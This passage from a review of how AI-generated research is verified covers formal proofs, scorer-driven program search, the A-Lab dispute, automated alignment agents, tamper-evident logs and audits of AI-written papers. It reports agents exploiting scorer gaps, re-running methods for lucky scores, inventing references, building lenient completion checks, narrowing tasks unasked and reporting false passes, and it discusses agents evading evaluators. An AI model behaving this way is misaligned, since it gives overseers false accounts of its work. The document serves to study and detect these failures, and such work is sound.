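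People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a formal version required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, it would be trivially true because no such n exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The formal statement can also be true and useful but differ from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October 2026 release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper.

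The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to read because experts had already vetted the few definitions it needs. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently announced it had formally proved, is much harder. The definitions it relies on take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is good evidence, but of a lower tier than the proof itself.

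A formal proof may also leave mathematicians without an explanation. Rubinstein is writing a readable account of the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the release, his draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. People need this draft to learn from the proof, though the theorem's truth does not depend on it.

Some mathematicians now wait for a proof checker to verify their results before announcing them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that in September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster released three results related to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, all verified in Lean. He held back another because its verification had not finished.

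### Program search with an automatic scorer

For many problems, nobody can state the goal as a theorem, but a program can score an attempt. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied this kind of scoring to mathematics. A language model wrote a short program, a scorer ran it and measured the result, and the best programs went back into the model's prompt as examples for the next attempt. AlphaEvolve (2025) ranks its programs with tests written for each task.

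FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each axis, with no three on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. The aim is to find the largest one. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Finding it took a great many attempts, but it is easy to check because any two points determine the one point that would complete their line. A checker goes through all 130,816 pairs and confirms that the third point is never in the set.

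This is why the method works even when the model is wrong most of the time. A bad program uses only a few seconds of computing before the scorer discards it. The scorer tests exactly the definition of a cap set, so any collection of 512 points that passes is a cap set, no matter how the program produced it.

Most scorers only approximate what people want. Suppose a search for fast programs that sort lists of numbers uses a scorer that measures speed and checks that the output is in ascending order. The fastest program returns an empty list, which counts as ordered. If the designers require the output to have the right length, a program can return a list of zeros. Once they also require the output to contain exactly the original numbers, a program has to sort the test lists to pass, but it may still fail on longer lists that the scorer doesn't test.

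A search tries so many programs that it is likely to find such gaps, and it then spreads the programs that exploit them, just as a generator spreads a flaw that its judge misses. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) describe how a search can appear to improve while its candidates turn into near-copies that exploit a quirk of the benchmark. They recommend recording which candidate descended from which, because this loss of variety is hard to see in any single program.

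Related systems apply the same design to science and engineering. Some search for equations, test them on held-back measurements, and check that the physical units agree. Others design computer chips and submit them to a verifier that hides the reference solutions. Ding and colleagues rate these checks highly but note that predicting held-back data well does not show that an equation is the physical law.

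### Laboratory loops and the dispute over A-Lab

CAMEO was the only externally validated loop in Ding and colleagues' survey. It searched mixtures of germanium, antimony and tellurium for better computer memory materials. After an X-ray instrument measured each sample, the software updated its map of which crystal structures form in which mixtures and chose the next sample to measure. It found a mixture that outperformed the standard material on the optical property CAMEO's builders wanted.

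CAMEO's main claim went little beyond its measurements. Ding and colleagues say that loops like CAMEO certify that a particular sample has a particular property. Such loops do not test whether the theory behind the search holds for materials outside the range they explored.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) made a more ambitious claim, that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 targeted new compounds in 17 days. The targets came mostly from computer predictions of stable crystals. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the products by X-ray diffraction, in which the atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks. Software fitted a model of the expected crystal to this pattern to determine whether the synthesis had worked, and changed the recipe if it had not.

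Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the same diffraction data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They disputed how the data had been interpreted, but not that the robots had made real powders and taken real measurements. Much of their objection concerned disorder. In the predicted crystals, each element occupies its own set of positions, but in a real sample two elements often share positions at random, and the disordered version is often a compound that chemists already know. The diffraction patterns of the two versions can differ by only a few weak peaks, and if the elements have similar numbers of electrons, X-rays may not distinguish the versions at all. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

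They also criticized the logic of the test. Software that fits the expected crystal to the data checks only whether that crystal could explain the pattern. To claim a new material, researchers must also try to explain the same pattern with known materials, including leftover ingredients and mixtures of simpler compounds. If those explain it adequately, there is no reason to infer a new material.

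A-Lab's builders responded in 2026 with a formal correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*), for which they reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand. They removed one compound that had been in the system's training data by mistake, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes, and classed four as inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the word no longer appears in the paper's title.

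The correction does not settle everything, because the two groups were partly answering different questions. Szymanski and colleagues asked whether the platform had made its targets, and they counted partly disordered versions as successes. Leeman and colleagues asked whether anything was new to science, and they treated an ordered crystal and its disordered version as different materials. In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the point about novelty, which had drawn most of the attention. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a material somebody made, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

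Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues ran a similar test with the stricter standard in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026). They tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable, melting the elements together in an electric arc. Only three formed a predicted ordered structure and were entirely new. A fourth had a new structure, but chemists had reported its composition in 1974. Ten formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones.

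They had removed known compounds from their list beforehand, mainly using the databases' own labels. A more thorough literature search later showed that three of the compounds they made were already known. One was listed in the standard catalogue of crystal structures, even though the Materials Project, a large database of computed materials, labelled it "theoretical". A-Lab had used the same label to decide which targets were new.

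These results do not give a general success rate for predicted materials. Arc melting is only one method, and a compound that fails to form this way might form by another. Di Gianluca and colleagues also cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within a well-understood chemical family, and another group that made none of 15 in a different family.

A language model running a laboratory can follow a correct protocol, get a real measurement, and still attach an unsupported explanation of why the reaction worked. The measurement shows only that the reaction took place, so it does not test the explanation.

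### Research without an oracle

An oracle here is an outside source of correct answers, and much research has none. An agent that predicts the result of a clinical trial cannot check its prediction before the trial is run. Ding and colleagues describe how builders of medical agents, lacking an oracle, make the agents' reasoning easy to trace. This helps a reviewer find bad inferences, but a report on a chest X-ray can point to a real shadow and still name the wrong disease.

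Alignment research, which tries to make AI models behave as people intend, is in a similar position because no instrument measures whether a model is honest. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) used public benchmarks instead. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a separate evaluator scored the result.

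For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

fraction closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. This removes one weakness in the scorer, because an agent can't succeed by exploiting a single benchmark. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

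The agents never saw the test examples, and the operating system blocked all access to another benchmark. They had to describe each method in writing before seeing its score, and a monitor checked the submitted code for rule-breaking.

Because a program could score each method, the agents were able to try 1,601 of them, far more than people could have assessed one by one. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their submitted ideas after seeing a score.

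The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores with normally distributed random error, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true value. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these cases an agent had re-run the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One such re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result. The hidden benchmark is better evidence, since luck on the visible benchmarks should not carry over to it.

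The check on the model's general abilities was weaker. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged them, but its tests were small, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. On the instruction-following test, the best method's score fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The results therefore rule out a collapse in the abilities tested, but not a smaller but real loss.

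Chen and colleagues also tested the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult conversations and another scores the responses. The best methods reduced bad behaviour in these conversations in almost every case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles, so this evidence is at the bottom of Ding and colleagues' ladder, although the agents had not optimized for Petri's scores. In a further experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 did optimize for those scores when training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, but Petri could no longer serve as an independent test of the result.

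Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they acknowledge that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. They also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might have found ways around the evaluator. Some kinds of bad behaviour are too new, or were too rare in earlier models, for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, so the agents would have no score to improve.

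## Recording the work and running it again

The researchers in Anthropic's alignment study kept records of more than the winning submissions, so they could spot agents re-running a method to get a higher score by luck. If the agents had submitted only their best method and its score, nobody could have told whether the score reflected luck or real progress.

Most checks on a finished paper depend on what someone saved during the work. An agent can't reliably reconstruct later which version of a file it ran or how many attempts it made, and if asked, it may make up a plausible answer.

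### What to save, and why

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact code that ran, including helper files and the scoring program | A different version may crash or give a different result |
| The exact data, and the split between training and test data | Without this, nobody could tell whether the forecasting baseline had one year of data or three |
| Software libraries, settings and hardware | The same code can behave differently on another machine |
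| Random seeds | With the seeds fixed, a changed score is less likely to be chance |
| The full execution log, including the model's prompts, tool calls and replies | It connects a reported number to the run that produced it |
| Every attempt, including failed and interrupted ones | The best of 50 runs is weaker evidence than the only run |
| A dated plan, saved before the results | It separates predictions from explanations that the agent found afterwards |

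Software is the easiest item to forget. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of notebooks (files that combine code with its output) from published biomedical papers. The listed software installed successfully for 10,388 notebooks, but only 1,203 of these ran without an error, and 879 gave the original result. The most common cause of failure was a software library that was missing or would not load.

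AI-written code fails in similar ways. Meng and colleagues re-ran the programs behind 75 AI-written papers. Five of the 15 programs from one system, AutoResearchClaw, crashed because they needed helper files that the system had left in another folder. A program from AI-Scientist-v2 tuned its settings only if a certain environment variable, a value stored outside the code, was absent. The variable was present during the re-run, so the program used its default settings and scored 22.34 instead of 26.26. On a scheduling task, random choices without a saved seed moved scores by 2 to 3%.

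Unlike older software, agents depend on a language model, and a provider can change the model behind a name. The test system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore stores both the model name that the researcher requested and the one that the provider reports. Ding and colleagues cite work in which changing only a prompt's formatting moved scores by up to 76 points. They count a trace as complete only if it has the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs needed to reconstruct the run, so a screenshot or a selected transcript is not enough.

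Failed attempts need their own label. The instructions for *EviGraph* (2026), a research agent, distinguish valid, failed and missing runs, and forbid the agent from inferring that a run succeeded from a plan or code alone. If an agent has written a script but never run it, the run is missing and should count neither for nor against the hypothesis.

EviGraph also compares each result with a prediction registered in advance and labels the prediction as supported, mixed, unsupported or impossible to assess. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) has to save its plans under version control before it runs the experiments that use them. In the forecasting example, a good plan would have named the training data for both models, and a reader could have noticed the unequal comparison before any model ran.

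The same project provides one command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model. The command presumably works from the models' replies, which the project saves. This makes the check cheap and repeatable, but it tests only the analysis, not whether the models would give the same replies again.

### What research systems release

Few systems release enough to allow a full re-run. The fuller counts from Ding and colleagues' August 2026 survey of 24 runnable systems are:

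| Released or reported | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| How the reported result was chosen | 16 of 24 | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 | 38% |
| Any method for checking novelty | 9 of 24 | 38% |

A system needed only seeds or traces, not both, to count in the fourth row, so the share that released everything needed for a re-run may be lower still. Ding and colleagues did not run any of the code, so the 83% measures how many systems have public code, some of which may not work.

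One person assigned all the labels after reading the full papers. A second person relabelled ten of the systems, and the two agreed 90% of the time on released materials but only 60% of the time on novelty checks and on how results were chosen. The second person read only the abstracts, which seldom mention seeds or code. The agreement rates therefore measure how consistently people apply the labels but do not confirm the first person's reading of the papers. There are so few systems in total that changing one label moves the share of systems with that label by four percentage points.

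### Why a record the agent can edit proves little

If Chen's research agent finished a task without leaving the required evidence, the design allowed it one or two attempts to regenerate that evidence, for example by logging files again or recreating a run's identifier. This keeps a logging fault from invalidating work the agent actually did. But an entry the agent creates after failing a check is much weaker evidence than one another program made during the experiment.

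A coding agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually also writes the record of the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

A common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data that changes if any character changes. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody altered the false entries after they were written.

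Careful reading did not reliably reveal which records had been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and gave the altered and original copies to three language models and a panel of people. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. The people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

Records can also go wrong without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those records showed that they were missing.

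Dai and colleagues add a second record that the harness cannot write to. One part logs all messages to and from the model, and another logs the programs that start and the files that change. A script then compares the two records. Anything found only in the second record was omitted by the harness, and anything found only in the harness's record was fabricated or altered. On new runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the script found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

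The outside record needs both the message log and the log of programs. In one test, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw it, so the false result entered the message log too. The log of programs still contained the failed test's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. These runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever runs the outside record is honest. The record would be much larger for research that takes days, but the principle should still apply.

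K-Dense BYOK, the research assistant that Brueckner and colleagues built, follows part of this principle. The application logs the agent's work, and the agent has no tool for writing to the log. However, the log does not yet capture the software environment, so the agent records that itself. This is a serious gap because missing software often stops a re-run.

The people running an agent may also want to change its results. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose a signed record that researchers cannot alter afterwards. To use their tool, K-Veritas, a researcher adds a short prefix to the command that starts an experiment. The tool records the output, hardware activity, and hashes of the code and data, then sends a single hash of the whole record to an outside service, which signs it with a key the researcher doesn't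 have. The service also counts every run under the tool, including failed and interrupted ones, so a reader can see how many attempts a reported result came from.

A researcher can still do extra runs without the tool and hide them, and a modified operating system can feed the tool false readings. Keita and Homan acknowledge both problems but argue that the record makes fraud harder, because it would take real computing or a compromised machine instead of a text editor. They also point out that registering a plan in advance does not show that the reported numbers came from following it, so a signed record and a registered plan serve different purposes.

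### Linking the record to each claim

A complete log can be too long to be useful, since one run may contain hundreds of model and tool calls. Yin and colleagues therefore propose that agents store each claim as a separate entry, linked to its evidence and to the result of any check. In their example, a draft includes an improvement of 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log records a smaller gain or none. The claim's entry links to the row and value in the results table, and a checking program adds the verdict "unsupported" along with both numbers. A reviewer can then retrieve all the unsupported claims in a paper without reading the rest of the log.

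The proposal has five minimum requirements. Systems should:

- give every important research object, such as a table or a version of the code, a permanent identifier;
- record each step that turns one object into another;
- attach every score to the specific object it judges;
- link each claim to its evidence;
- log human interventions and rejected candidates.

Entries can only be added, so a corrected claim appears alongside the old one. This also preserves negative results, which are easily lost when a system keeps only its latest state.

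*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) extends the idea to groups of agents that build on each other's work. Nobody can change a published entry, so a correction is a new entry that names the old one and explains the replacement. Authors must also mark which parts of an entry may serve as evidence, and other agents may cite only those parts as evidence. This makes it harder for an agent to use another's speculation as data. An agent can still mark poor data as evidence, and Pratt deliberately leaves judgments of quality to readers.

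### ScientistOne: record first, write second

ScientistOne, a system that Meng and colleagues at Google presented in May 2026, applies these ideas as it takes a research problem to a finished paper. Its underlying standard, Chain-of-Evidence, requires recorded links from every claim to a source such as a publication, a log or the code.

The system starts with two to four papers on the topic and follows their citations through Semantic Scholar, a database of academic literature. This produces 2,000 to 5,000 candidates, and the system selects up to 100 of them to read in full. All references in the final paper come from the database, so the writing model never has to supply one from memory.

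Several agents then develop solutions in parallel, and a separate evaluator scores each version. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's later account, describes the collected scores as a strict, read-only record. The system removes solutions it has flagged for breaking the task's rules, picks the highest-scoring one that remains, and tests which parts of that solution matter.

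The system starts writing only then, beginning with an outline. Every factual claim in the outline has a tag that names its source, such as a line in the log, an entry in the score file or a reference. A program checks that each source exists and that the main score matches the record, while a language model looks for exaggeration and unfair comparisons. The system revises the outline up to twice. If too few claims have support, it can stop without producing a paper.

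Turning the outline into prose can introduce new errors, so a component called the Claim Verifier checks the draft again. It compares numbers with the logs, citations with the abstracts of the cited papers, and statements about the method with the experiment log. The system then rewrites unsupported sentences to match their sources, or removes them if it can't. According to Meng and Pfister, however, the system restates such claims conservatively instead of removing them.

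Two of these checks are weak. The citation check uses only the abstract, so in the forecasting example it would miss the words "one year" if they appeared only in the body of the source. The method check looks for wording that overlaps with a log that the problem-solving agent itself keeps, so an error in that log could pass into the paper.

### The four-part audit

Meng and colleagues also designed an audit that works on any system's finished paper, code and bibliography:

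1. **Re-run the score.** A language model finds the main score in the paper. The auditors run the submitted code on the benchmark's own evaluator five times and compare the results.
2. **Inspect the code for rule-breaking.** Five language-model judges look for code that exploits the evaluator or contains ready-made answers, and the majority decides.
3. **Look up every reference.** A program searches several academic databases, and a language model resolves near-matches.
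4. **Compare the method section with the code.** Language-model judges vote on whether the paper describes what the code does. Leaving out details is acceptable, but describing a different algorithm is not.

The first check needs a tolerance because some evaluators give slightly different scores each time:

allowed difference = the larger of 1% and 3 × (standard deviation ÷ average score)

If five runs averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, a reported score could differ by 1.5% and still pass.

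They applied the audit to ScientistOne and four other systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computer engineering problems, such as sending data cheaply between cloud providers, for a total of 75 papers.

| System | Scores that matched | Papers with rule-breaking code | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
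| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Among the four other systems, up to 21% of references were invented, as few as 42% of scores matched, and between 20% and 80% of method sections agreed with the code. Each system wrote 15 papers, but the score check covers only 12. It leaves out the three papers on one of the five problems, because the score for that problem depends partly on how fast the code runs, which varies between machines. The reference check counts bibliography entries instead of papers. ScientistOne's papers had about 55 entries each, or roughly 830 in all, so the 337 entries checked seem to cover only part of its bibliographies.

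The results for references are good evidence that retrieval works. AI-Scientist-v2 also took its references from database results and invented none. DeepScientist had search tools and instructions to use them, but it never used them in its 15 runs and wrote every reference from memory. AutoResearchClaw's three failures were all the same wrong title for a real paper, copied from a list its developers had compiled by hand.

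The method results have a similar explanation. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent could not see how the code worked, so it invented names and descriptions for the algorithms. In one paper it described a fast approximate model of costs, but the code ran the full simulator every time.

The comparison is less fair to AI-Scientist-v2. Meng and colleagues had to adapt it heavily, and they attribute most of its rule-breaking to a poor fit between its design and the benchmark. They also added a step that submitted its highest-scoring program, but its papers described the program its own model had selected, and the two programs differed in all 15 runs. They advise against comparing this system on rule-breaking or on agreement between method and code, but they consider its scores valid. The added step may also have affected some of those scores.

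ScientistOne's own results also warrant caution. Meng and colleagues built both the system and the audit, and the audit measures the properties that they designed the system to have. Two of the four checks depend on language-model judges that use Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that all five systems ran on. People reviewed every failure that the first three checks reported and a sample of the verdicts on methods, but they did not search systematically for failures that the audit had missed.

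The audit missed at least one rule-breaking paper. The task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it faster, and one of ScientistOne's programs moved values into the wrong columns. The evaluator counted rows and characters but did not check that values stayed in their columns. Only one of the five judges objected, so the paper passed, and ScientistOne's count of rule-breaking papers should be at least one. Programs from DeepScientist and AI-Researcher also moved values into the wrong columns, and a majority of the judges caught only the one from AI-Researcher.

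Candidate solutions exploited the score more often when ScientistOne could search more. In single test runs on this task, almost none did so with a limit of 100 evaluations, about half did with 200, and about 70% did with 500.

### What a successful re-run leaves open

DeepScientist's version of the column trick scored 0.697, and the auditors got the same score when they ran the code again. A re-run uses the same evaluator as the original, so code that exploits a gap in the evaluator will exploit it again. Similarly, if an agent tries 50 seeds and reports the best, anyone who re-runs the code with the saved seed will get the same lucky score.

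The code behind a reproducible score may also not implement the method the paper describes. One of ScientistOne's papers on moving data between clouds described an evolutionary search guided by a language model. The submitted code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model, yet its score matched the reported one.

A matching score doesn't show whether the experiment was a good one. Keita and Homan make the same point about their signed records, since a poorly controlled experiment is still poor when its numbers are verified. All 12 of ScientistOne's tested scores matched, but an automated reviewer accepted only 6 of its 15 papers. Across all five systems, the reviewer's most common complaints were missing comparisons with published methods and tests that measured only a proxy. An automated reviewer's verdict is weak evidence, but re-running the work could not have resolved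 either complaint, because the necessary experiments were never done.

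## Tracing each reported number to the experiment that produced it

In their audit, Meng and colleagues re-ran only the main score of each paper, but a paper usually contains many more numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) extracted 14,577 numbers from 99 papers written by AI agents, or about 147 per paper. Any of these could be a real result from the wrong experiment. Checking them means tracing each one to the run, dataset or source it came from (its provenance).

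Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected these papers for *Into the Unknown* to test whether agents can do open-ended research. They cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (2025), which gave agents open-ended machine learning problems and found that roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks ended in fabricated or invalidated results. That figure does not separate invented results from real ones that were invalid for another reason.

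### Fifteen unpublished research directions

Unsolved research problems have no answer key, so Lee and colleagues recruited ten scientists, nearly all with present or past ties to US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and listed the conditions each follow-up would have to meet. The goal of some is a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. About half are exploratory, with goals such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, so the agent also has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

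Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' answers into task descriptions and marking schemes, and the scientists made 112 edits to these. Nine agents then attempted all 15 tasks. They saw every condition in advance and had the original paper with its code and data, internet access and no time limit. Agents often stopped before finishing, so Lee and colleagues let each one review and continue its work for up to five rounds.

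The marking schemes consist of detailed questions grouped under three conditions:

- Integrity: the work contains no fabrication and no unverifiable claims. For example, every reported number has to trace back to an entry in the logs.
- Completeness: the submission includes the paper, the code and all the records that the task requires.
- Sufficiency: the results reach the standard that the scientist set.

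A paper meets a condition only if it passes every question under it. This standard is demanding because each paper has about 18 integrity questions. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each question would pass all 18 only 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore also counted the papers that passed at least 90% of the questions.

### What was wrong with the papers

None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity.

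| Agent | Papers passing every integrity question (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% | Share of integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
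| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

Strict grading explains some of the failures of the top three agents, but not those of the other six, which failed at least a third of the integrity questions on average. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none was sufficient. Even at the 90% level, only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers had sufficient results.

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and the code, found in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results. Nearly all the papers (128) also lacked adequate supporting records, such as a plan dated before the tests or a training log for each random seed.

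GPT-6 Astra judged each paper four times, for 540 judgments in all. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted the verdicts by type of question. Papers failed 52% of the questions about whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those about tracing numbers, but only 1% of those about values written into the code. In typical cases, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

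Lack of technical skill is not the whole explanation. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 100 research problems with solutions that a program could score, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat established expert solutions on 86% of them. The benchmark scores only the solution, so an agent can do well without describing its work accurately.

### How agents lost track of their own work

Lee and colleagues also searched the step-by-step records of 64 runs for three behaviours they had chosen in advance. An AI model marked possible cases, and three researchers checked them. The runs came from seven of the nine agents. The other two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were among the three agents that ever passed on integrity, so the findings mostly describe the weaker agents.

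Lenient self-checking appeared in 58 of the 64 runs. In one of them, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. The agent then built its completion check from the script instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. GPT-5.6 Sol produced all six runs without lenient self-checking.

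In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on anyway. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a model of how atoms interact in metals. After many attempts to improve the model, it acknowledged that the model still needed too much data and did worse than the existing method on three further metals. It then wrote up these results instead of trying another approach. Because it disclosed the shortfall in the paper, it failed to complete the task but did not misreport its results.

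Agents narrowed the task without permission in 21 runs. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 had to run its method on four test problems, using two layouts of a quantum chip. On one layout it skipped the two problems that needed the most computation and filled in results from another method, arguing that the two methods would behave identically there. The argument may have been sound, and the agent recorded the substitution in its notes. But its completion check covered only the other layout, and the agent reported a pass for both.

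Some of these cases are harmless. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 ran a baseline once instead of ten times because the baseline would have given the same answer every time. Lee and colleagues still counted this as narrowing, because the task required ten runs.

Giving an agent more time would probably not have helped. Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent and found that it did not pass more questions in the longer ones.

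### Fabricated and misattributed numbers

The judge's verdicts show that a paper failed, but not whether an unsupported number was invented or came from the wrong experiment. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. They could not find the remaining six.

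Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong source. The estimate corrects for the sample, which deliberately included extra numbers that a program had already traced. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992, a measure of a quantum simulation's accuracy, as the new method's result when it was the baseline's. Other papers reported a standard deviation as an average error, or one seed's result as the average over several seeds.

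Invented and misattributed numbers need different remedies. A single invented number casts doubt on everything else in the paper, whereas a misattributed one may need only a correction, though that correction can overturn the conclusion.

The 81% figure is weaker evidence against fabrication than it seems, because an agent's files contain so many values that an invented number will usually match one by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed each of 1,351 numbers from the papers, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would probably have matched something anyway, the same number that did. Some matches, like the baseline's 0.9992, are too specific to dismiss as chance, but others are probably coincidences, such as an overhead factor of 1.57 that matched only a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.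 Alfaqeeh and colleagues report "a few" such matches with unrelated lines, without giving a count.

The labels are fairly reliable. Two members of the research team agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, after one of them corrected four labels to fit the written rules.

The estimate also covers only numerical results, while fabrication includes reporting work that never took place. Under this broader definition, the judge found fabrication in half of the papers. Some cases may be innocent, since an agent that planned to run ten seeds but ran nine could have left the plan's wording in the paper.

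### Why searching for the number fails

In a variant of the forecasting example, the agent tests both models in winter and summer and saves four average errors. The paper then reports that the weather model's winter error was 2.37%.

| Label in the results file | Error | Label words that also appear near the number in the paper | Context score |
|---|---|---|---|
| weather, winter, error | 2.58% | 3 | 0.25 |
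| weather, summer, error | 2.31% | 2 | 0.16 |
| baseline, winter, error | 2.71% | 2 | 0.16 |
| baseline, summer, error | 2.37% | 1 | 0.08 |

A program that searches the file for 2.37 finds it and accepts the claim, but the number is the baseline's summer error. Using it for winter makes the weather model's improvement look like 13% instead of 5%, and re-running the experiment would not expose the mistake either.

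Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this kind of search on their labelled numbers. It found almost every traceable number, but it also accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in their first sample and 87% in a second sample kept aside for testing.

### Checking the context as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the label on each matching value. It uses fixed rules and no language model, and it reads only machine-written files such as logs and results tables, so an agent's own prose cannot count as evidence. The score for each match is:

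context score = shared words ÷ (√(distinct words in both contexts) × √(words around the number in the paper))

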